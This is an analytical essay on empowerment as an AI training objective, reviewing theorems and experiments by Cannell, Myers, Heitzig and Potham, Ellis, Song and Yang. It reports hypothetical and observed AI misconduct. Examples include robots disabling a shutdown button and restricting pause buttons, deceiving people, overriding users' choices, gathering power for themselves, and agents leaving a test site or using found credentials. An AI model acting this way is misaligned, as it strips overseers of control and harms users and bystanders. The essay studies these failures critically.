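$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1}\ \text{plan}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx \text{plan}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

Here w is the state of the world at time t, V is how much a person values it, and P is how much power the person has in it. As discounting vanishes, the best plan for gaining power should approach the best plan for realising the person's values. Cannell presents this, without proof, as roughly what instrumental convergence implies for a wide class of values. He also uses it to answer the worry that proxies fail when a system optimises them hard. He argues that power should be an exception because long-term plans for nearly all values involve gaining it.

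Priya and Tom agree about the course but disagree about the tickets, so the argument is good evidence that power approximates how people should prepare, and weaker evidence that it approximates what they should do afterwards. Preparation also has no natural end. If savings grow by 5% a year and their owner discounts by 3%, waiting another year multiplies the value of any purchase by 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.02. The calculation is the same every year, so an assistant that followed it would never let the owner buy anything. Charlie Steiner similarly objects in a comment on the essay that an AI that aims to make you powerful would oppose your spending that power. It would treat a means as an end, like Marklund and colleagues' agent on its stepping stone.

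Such a system would also be hard to supervise. Cannell accepts that an AI built to empower people would begin by gathering power for itself, since that would help it empower them later. A selfish AI would begin the same way, so people couldn't tell the two apart from their early behaviour.

### When people want fewer options

People sometimes want to close off their options, and they don't want an assistant to hinder them. One commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* mentions tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then go on far fewer kinds of holiday.

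The commenter JenniferRM asks what the AI would do if someone decided to die after 500 full years of life. Cannell answers that it would try to prevent this, as would an ideal AI, because nearly everyone who is suicidal would choose to have their suffering relieved if they could. Another commenter points out that euthanasia is legal in several countries. Cannell's answer is persuasive when suffering can be relieved, but it doesn't apply to the protesters or the family, who have nothing to be cured of.

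Empowerment also leaves out the value of present experience. Someone who spends $100 on a good meal alone at home gets pleasure, but empowerment counts only the loss of $100 worth of options. Cannell concedes that empowerment approximates only the long-term component of what people value, and says this is why the title includes "almost". He would have the AI learn the short-term component from people, which he expects to be much easier, and use empowerment for the rest.

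This concession brings back the problems of learning a reward, at least for the short term, and someone has to decide where the long term begins. One commenter notes that an assistant would never let its owner spend money if its horizon were too long, but would neglect the future if it were too short.

Cannell's essay argues that the values empowerment leaves out are the ones most likely to change as people and their culture develop, so fixing them in a machine could be disastrous. A critic replies that these values also determine what sort of future people get, since power is as useful to someone who wants to fill the universe with paperclips as to anyone else. Cannell expects competition to favour values related to power in any case, but even if he is right, that gives people no reason to welcome the result. He finds it plausible, for example, that an AI maximising human empowerment would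 favour a future in which people upload their minds to computers and the biological population shrinks.

The same critic asks how the formula would treat two possible actions. The AI could earn money on Monday and give it to its owner on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing the owner into being hungrier for power. Either might leave the owner more powerful for life. Cannell replies that an AI smarter than people would get better results by earning the money itself. That makes brainwashing less likely, but the formula doesn't penalise it.

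### A guarantee on average

Myers and colleagues proved a more precise link between empowerment and reward. Their version, effective empowerment, uses the way the person actually behaves instead of the most informative way they could behave:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here a is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a later state chosen at random, with near states more likely to be chosen than distant ones, and I is how much knowing a tells you about s⁺. If the future looks the same whatever the person does, effective empowerment is 0.

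Now suppose the person could have any of a large number of rewards, and let J be their average return across all of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem says that when γ is close enough to 1,

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where e is about 2.72 and β is how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. If β is 10 and effective empowerment is 1, the average return is at least 0.27. If effective empowerment is 4, it is at least 0.54.

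The proof has two main steps. First, the person's starting point stops mattering in the long run, so an action can help predict the distant future only by revealing what the person wants. Second, someone who chooses noisily reveals much about their wants only if some actions are considerably better for them than others, because otherwise they choose almost at random. High effective empowerment therefore means that the person's choices earn noticeably more reward than random ones would.

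The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The person is noisily rational. They have some reward, and the more return an action brings, the more often they take it, given how the assistant behaves.
- The person is no likelier to want one state of the world than another.
- The person can eventually reach every state.
- The assistant looks far enough ahead, which means that γ is close to 1.

Myers and colleagues are right that their assistant never has to work out which reward a person has. But their guarantee assumes that the person has a reward, and that the person's mistakes follow much the same pattern that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes for raters. It therefore doesn't cover people whose values don't fit a single reward, such as the judge who can't compare justice with mercy.

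The assumption that people are equally likely to want any state is itself a claim about what they value. It implies that a homeowner is as likely to want to be in a cupboard as in bed. The proof can work with other assumptions, but Myers and colleagues say that the objective then needs a correction to favour the states people are more likely to want, and someone would have to find out which states those are. The assumption that every state remains within reach fits a kitchen where the cook can always start another dish, but it fits badly when a step is permanent, as with a death or a birth, and options matter most in those cases.

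An assistant can also raise the guaranteed minimum for the average return while the actual average falls. With β at 10, raising effective empowerment from 0.25 to 1 raises that minimum from 0.14 to 0.27, but the actual average could drop from 0.8 to 0.5. Because the guarantee covers an average over possible rewards, an assistant could also open up three rooms by blocking a fourth, which wouldn't help an owner who wanted the fourth.

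The theorem also involves only one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how widening one person's options can shrink a bystander's. Myers and colleagues warn developers to be careful about whom they empower, and note that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a tool for handicapping political opponents.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective for a whole population and measures power differently, by how likely people are to reach each of many possible goals.

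This fixes a weakness in ordinary empowerment. A comment on Cannell's essay describes a person in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person has enormous influence but no way to get anything they want. Cannell had noticed a similar problem. Typing the right string of characters today would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive measure of empowerment counts the money as practically yours.

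For Heitzig and Potham, a goal is a set of states in which it counts as achieved, such as all the states in which the owner is in the garden. The person's capability for goal g in state s is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where s′ is the next state, and C is 0 if everything ends before the person gets there. It is the chance of reaching the goal, with a discount γₕ for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

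$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose a machine has four buttons that lead to four different outcomes, and those outcomes are the only goals. If the buttons have labels, a person can get any outcome with certainty, so their power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Without labels, they have a one-in-four chance of getting what they want, so their power is log₂(4 × (1/4)²) = −2 bits. Ordinary empowerment is 2 bits either way. A robot that maximised this power would have a reason to label the buttons.

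It would also have a reason not to offer too many of them. Suppose someone chooses correctly between two options 95% of the time, and makes more mistakes as the list grows. In Heitzig and Potham's model of such a person, the figures are:

| Options | Chance of getting the one they want | Ordinary empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.0 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 2.3 bits | 1.8 bits |
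| 19 | 53% | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

This person has the most power with 19 options, whereas a robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could. To find that number, the robot must know how the person would pursue each goal and how often they would make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to separate their mistakes from their aims. So the robot still has to judge how well people choose, even though it doesn't have to guess what they want.

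Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from axioms. For instance, all goals count equally, adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, and power adds up across situations that don't affect each other. Power also increases when a likely goal becomes likelier at the expense of an unlikely one. Together, the axioms determine the logarithm and the sum, leaving only ζ to choose. The axioms for capability are less restrictive, so Heitzig and Potham used the simplest formula that satisfied them, which they call a pragmatic choice.

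### Sharing power between people

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where Iₕ is the power of person h and ξ is a positive number. With ξ set to 1, two people who have 3 bits and 1 bit give a sum of 1/8 + 1/2, and P is about 0.68. Two people with 2 bits each give 1/4 + 1/4, and P is 1. The total number of bits is the same, but the equal split scores higher.

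Several axioms lead to this formula. It makes no difference who has which amount of power. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, as long as the weaker one doesn't overtake the stronger. Adding an infinitely powerful person to the group changes nothing, so the powerful count for very little.

The axioms don't fix ξ, which determines how far the robot may sacrifice one person for others. Suppose three people each have 1 bit, enough to choose between two goals, and a change would leave one with no choice and give the others 3 bits each. With ξ at 1, the change raises P from −0.58 to −0.32, so the robot should make it, but with ξ at 2 it lowers P from 0.42 to −0.04, so the robot shouldn't. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for one person losing theirs, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That limit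 is one other person when ξ is 1, three when ξ is 2, and about a million when ξ is 20.

The full objective also covers the future:

$$L = -\log_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[D^{\rho}\big], \qquad D = \sum_{n \ge 0} \gamma_r^{n}\, 2^{-\eta P_n}$$

Here Pₙ is the group's power n steps from now, γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor, η controls how strongly it avoids periods of low power, and ρ controls how strongly it avoids uncertainty. The robot takes actions with a higher L more often, and the designer also sets how strongly it favours them. It doesn't always take the action with the highest L, because Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to miss some aspects of power that always maximising L might damage.

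### Which goals count?

The formulas don't use anyone's actual goals, but someone has to list the possible goals. Suppose a robot has time to unlock either the garden or a library with eight chairs before its owner gets home. If the list contains "be in the garden" and "be in the library", the two are equally good. If it contains each chair as a separate goal instead of the library, the library is worth 3 bits and the garden 0. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in far more variations than others and that this can distort the measure. They also describe a version in which every possible state of the world is a goal. The result then depends on how finely the designer's model divides the world into states, much as ordinary empowerment depends on the choice of sensors.

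Counting all goals equally is also a value judgement. It gives being able to walk again the same weight as being able to sit in the next chair along. Heitzig and Potham took inspiration from Sen's capability approach, but Sen was concerned with opportunities that people have reason to value. Without that condition, the designer does not have to decide which opportunities are important, but the measure can favour trivial choices because there are more of them.

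Comparing people raises the same issue. Heitzig and Potham (2025) point out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the proposal, that a chance always lies between 0 and 1. Nobody can therefore be a "utility monster", a person whose feelings are so intense that they outweigh everyone else's. But the measure also removes ordinary differences in intensity. A chance to eat counts the same for someone who is starving as for someone who has just had lunch. Harsanyi's theorem left open how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and the weighting used here is an assumption.

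A designer could give more weight to goals that people are more likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest an assistant that starts with no idea what people want and updates its beliefs as it watches them. This would fall somewhere between their own proposal and an assistance game. The assistant would serve people better when it guessed correctly, but it would have to infer their goals after all.

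### Protecting people from their own choices

A robot that widens people's options can still overrule them, which is sometimes welcome. Suppose a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and discounts later outcomes by 1% per step. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

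That result is for a robot that cares only about people's present power. A patient robot, which also cares about their future power, may remove some of their options. Suppose a couple can spend each evening at the cinema, in a restaurant or with friends, or can decide to have a child. To exaggerate, suppose that after having a child they spend every evening at home. The robot doesn't know what they want, so it treats the four choices as equally likely. If it leaves all four open, the couple have 2 bits of power until they choose to have a child and none afterwards. If it prevents them from having a child, they have about 1.6 bits forever. With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the formula for L favours prevention whenever γᵣ is more than a third. When γᵣ is 0.9, the sum D, which the robot tries to keep small, is 3.3 if it interferes and 7.7 if it doesn't.

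A defender could reply that a child also makes new goals possible, such as teaching someone to swim. If the list contains enough such goals, the robot will leave the couple alone. But their freedom to have a child then depends on how many parental goals the designer thought to include.

Heitzig and Potham also consider whether the robot would let people switch it off. A pause button gives people an extra choice, so the robot will usually allow one, unless it expects them to use it so often that they lose more from its absence than they gain from the choice. By their formulas, with the same settings, a patient robot whose help adds 3 bits will accept a pause button only if it expects to be paused less than about a seventh of the time. In most versions of their example, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because the loss of its help would be permanent. Heitzig and Potham aren't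 sure that this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases human power according to their measure, but people would most need the button if that measure were wrong.

Harmful goals count towards power like any others. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to hand over something dangerous only if it believes the person most probably won't harm themselves with it. They expect more reluctance when the danger is to others, because the robot gives extra weight to people who lose power. They don't support these predictions with a formal analysis, and the predictions cover only harms that reduce someone's options. If a person wants to humiliate a colleague or torment a cat, and no human would lose any options, the robot has no reason under this objective to refuse.

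Heitzig and Potham's objective gives honesty no value of its own. They acknowledge that the robot might deceive people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them cooperate. They suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts, and a designer would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

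## What happens when assistants are trained to widen people's options?

Researchers have trained assistants to clear obstacles, land a simulated spacecraft, cook and complete code without telling them what the user was trying to do. Real people took part in two of these studies, and programs played the users in the others.

### Clearing a path

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) put a simulated person on a small grid among blocks too heavy for the person to move. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. To estimate the person's empowerment, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different arrangements they produced.

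In 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre of the grid, the person always reached the goal with help from the assistant trained to widen options, taking 4.8 steps on average. A rival assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements. Given two possible goals, one of them correct, it also always succeeded, in an average of 2.6 steps. When the real goal wasn't on its list, it succeeded 55% of the time. Sometimes it put a block on the real goal, and the person waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information about the goal.

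Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing site, with a copilot program sharing the controls. One copilot earned a reward for landing in the right place. The other also earned a small bonus whenever random manoeuvres would end in widely scattered positions, which is a quick substitute for measuring empowerment. The bonus raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. Players' comments suggest that the second copilot kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the sideways thrusters.

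This is good evidence that a bonus for controllability can improve an ordinary reward, but the copilot still needed the ordinary reward. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing. Landing reduces the available options because a craft that has landed can't go anywhere else.

### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Random simulations become unreliable when a great many things could happen. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues instead train networks on records of play. One network sees the current situation and what the human and the assistant have just done, and has to pick out which of several later situations really followed. Another network does the same without seeing the human's action. If that action made a difference, the first network should do better. The gap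 between their scores estimates

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a_R, a_H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a_R)}$$

where s is the current situation, s⁺ the later one, and a_R and a_H are the actions of the assistant and the human. The assistant receives this number as its reward. Suppose soup is ready a minute later 25% of the time, but 50% of the time if the cook has just picked up an onion. When the cook picks up an onion and soup follows, the assistant earns 1 bit.

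On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method did as well as random simulation, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooking game, with a program that imitated human players as the cook. The scores were:

| Kitchen | Contrastive estimate | Inferring the reward | Random simulations | Assistant acting at random |
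|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive estimate, the new method, beat random behaviour by 21% to 40%. Its lead over reward inference is less impressive, because reward inference did no better than random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. AssistanceZero, the later Minecraft assistant that infers its user's blueprint, would be harder to beat.

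In the coordination ring, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, although a second pot was nearly full. The objective encourages the assistant to follow the cook's lead in this way, but filling the other pot might have produced soup sooner. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant able to restrict what it observes could hack its reward.

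### Completing only the predictable part

Coding assistants often suggest code that starts well and then goes wrong because they guess at a decision the programmer hasn't made yet. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to stop before such decisions.

They began with finished programs and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then judged how predictable the rest was, one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of text). The assistant learned to write the longest stretch that stayed under a threshold η:

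$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}$$

Here π̂ is the probability the language model gives to the whole stretch. Suppose a programmer has typed `for i in range(` and the finished program continues like this:

| Next piece of code | Chance of this piece | Chance of everything up to here | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `len(nums)` | 95% | 95% | 0.07 |
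| `):` and a new line | 99% | 94% | 0.09 |
| `total` | 30% | 28% | 1.8 |
| `+= nums[i]` | 80% | 23% | 2.1 |

With η at 0.32, the stretch must have a probability above 80%, so the assistant learns to finish the first line and stop. The programmer then decides what to do with each number.

The method needs no ratings from people, unlike the reward models that developers usually train. It doesn't strictly need human programmers either. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the training programs as attempts at 4,138 competition problems. The model that estimated predictability was given only the code written so far, without the problem the code was meant to solve.

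### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 18 people, who each wrote Python to simulate either a player walking on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants worked for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. One had the new training, and the other had no extra training but could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

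| Result | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred the trained assistant. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of 14 or more picking it would be 0.015, the p-value in the paper. The result is unlikely to be luck, but with so few people, the true share who would prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%. Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

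The trained assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was about two percentage points higher, a relative increase of 31%. People therefore accepted fewer suggestions in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21. They also deleted less of what they accepted, but the trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long, so there was less to delete. The paper doesn't report whether people got further with the problem.

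The assistant in this study also didn't reliably stop at real choices. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 after a pilot, so a stretch needed a probability of only about 6%. At that setting, the assistant in the example above would also learn to write `total += nums[i]`. A choice between two equally likely options adds 1 bit, so a training example could include three such choices before reaching the limit. The participants may have liked an assistant that was merely more restrained than the untrained one.

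### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues used the stricter threshold of 0.32 in a larger test on 554 competition problems. A language model simulated the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then writing at most 10 tokens of its own. The table shows the share of problems solved with each kind of assistant.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained on predictable text | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Best other baseline |
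|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

The new method came first every time, although its lead over the best baseline in the fourth row is within the margin of error. According to the paper's summary, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but that figure fits only the fifth row. The gains over training on the next 20 tokens range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%, which is still a large effect.

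The results don't include a programmer working alone, so they show which assistant was best but not whether any of them was better than no assistant.

Ellis and colleagues also show why acceptance is a poor measure of help. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, it accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to 10 tokens and solved 16% of the problems. With the assistant trained on predictable text, it accepted 32% of suggestions but solved 28% of the problems. The researchers therefore also used a score that counts only correct programs and falls as the programmer has to read or write more text. The new method came first on that score too.

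### Is stopping at uncertainty empowerment?

Ellis and colleagues argue that a programmer who types something predictable has little influence on what follows, and that if the assistant types it instead, the programmer's next action comes at a point where it matters more. The mathematics supports the first claim, because the information an action carries about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about the action itself. A fully predictable keystroke therefore has an empowerment of 0.

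An unpredictable keystroke can still be unimportant. Whether a programmer calls a variable `total` or `result` may be as hard to predict as which algorithm they choose, but only the algorithm affects whether the program works. The method treats the two choices alike. It also estimates uncertainty from the single choice the programmer made. If 99 programmers in 100 would write `i` and this one writes `k`, the estimate is 6.6 bits, although the real uncertainty is 0.08 bits.

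The method also looks only one step ahead, because it sets γ to 0. The theorem linking empowerment to reward requires γ close to 1, so it offers no guarantee here. In Myers and colleagues' grid, an assistant that maximised only immediate empowerment did far worse than one with γ set to 0.9.

A simpler explanation for the results is that an assistant makes fewer mistakes if it stops when it is unsure. One could test this by cutting off an untrained assistant's suggestions when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, but none of the baselines did that. Nobody measured the programmers' empowerment either, so the experiments support the training method better than they support the theory behind it.

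### When influence and success come apart

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured the empowerment of AI agents rather than that of their users. They wanted to know whether it could indicate an agent's capability without anyone having to write test questions. Their method works much like Myers and colleagues', but adds a network that turns text into numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same situation.

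In small text games, where the researchers could calculate empowerment directly, their estimates of it were close to the true values. Agents with more empowerment tended to earn more reward. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward (1 would mean identical rankings) was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of four sites. On the fourth, a shopping site, the two were almost unrelated, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. Across the whole test, the correlation was only 0.39.

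Some of the exceptions would matter a lot if developers used such an estimate as a training target. One model scored well on empowerment and badly on its tasks because it left the test site in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and received varied error messages. The estimate counted this variety as influence, so the weaker models scored higher. An assistant rewarded for its user's empowerment might learn to make the user's actions produce many different but useless results.

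Song and colleagues suggest using estimated empowerment to monitor agents. They hid a username and password on a page of a shopping site's administration system, and one agent found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment jumped when it typed valid details but not invalid ones. An overseer could use such jumps to notice an agent gaining access to something important, without listing every possible case in advance.

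### A key and a locked door

In a small 2025 simulation, Heitzig and Potham tested their own measure, which counts the goals a person can reach. A person stood behind a locked door on a grid, and a robot could fetch the key. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and didn't know which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

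Moving aside is the most interesting step, because a robot rewarded only for opening doors might have stayed in the doorway. But the simulation had one layout, one person and no rival method, and only the door separated the person from the rest of the grid. It didn't test how the robot would share power between people, or any of the predictions about confirmation requests and pause buttons. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham leave larger tests to a companion paper. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) continues the theoretical work by connecting their kind of measure to ordinary empowerment.

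### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager leaves fewer for everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Claire Yang and colleagues, gives this example and tests the problem in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. It counts the bystander as disempowered if their empowerment, measured three steps ahead, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

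They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
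| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by getting in the way. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Others did harm by doing nothing. One left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

The two objectives gave similar results for the weaker assistants and very different ones for the most capable. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant modelled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to stop them. The comparison may also make both assistants in the last row look better than they are, since an assistant acting at random would sometimes freeze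 the bystander too.

Maximising the user's empowerment was therefore less harmful to bystanders than pursuing the user's goal, but it still harmed them in over a quarter of layouts. In a preliminary test on 106 layouts where the bystander had lost power, adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective significantly increased that empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and say there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. Heitzig and Potham's formula, which gives extra weight to people with little power, is one possible answer, but their simulation included only one person.

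### Months, organisations and more capable systems

The programmers used each assistant for 15 minutes. Nobody checked whether, over several months, they would become more skilled or come to depend on the assistant for code they used to write themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that training for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's empowerment in the long run. It defines empowerment more broadly than influence in bits, including whether people come away with more clarity and confidence and are better able to act on their values. The 78% preference for the trained coding assistant also measures short-term satisfaction, so it can't show whether the training empowers people in the long run.

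The experiments with several people had no managers, rules or courts, and the bystander had no way to complain. In a real office, colleagues who kept losing their meeting rooms could change the booking policy, or the manager could use the assistant to stop them. The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' experiments planned their routes by a fixed method and never adapted to the assistant.

None of these assistants was capable enough to test the main worries about the objective either. The coding assistants only suggested a line or two at a time, so they had no chance to gather resources for themselves first, as Cannell expects a powerful system to do, or to resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham call for trials with real people in large, safety-critical settings, and for independent researchers to try to make the whole approach fail.
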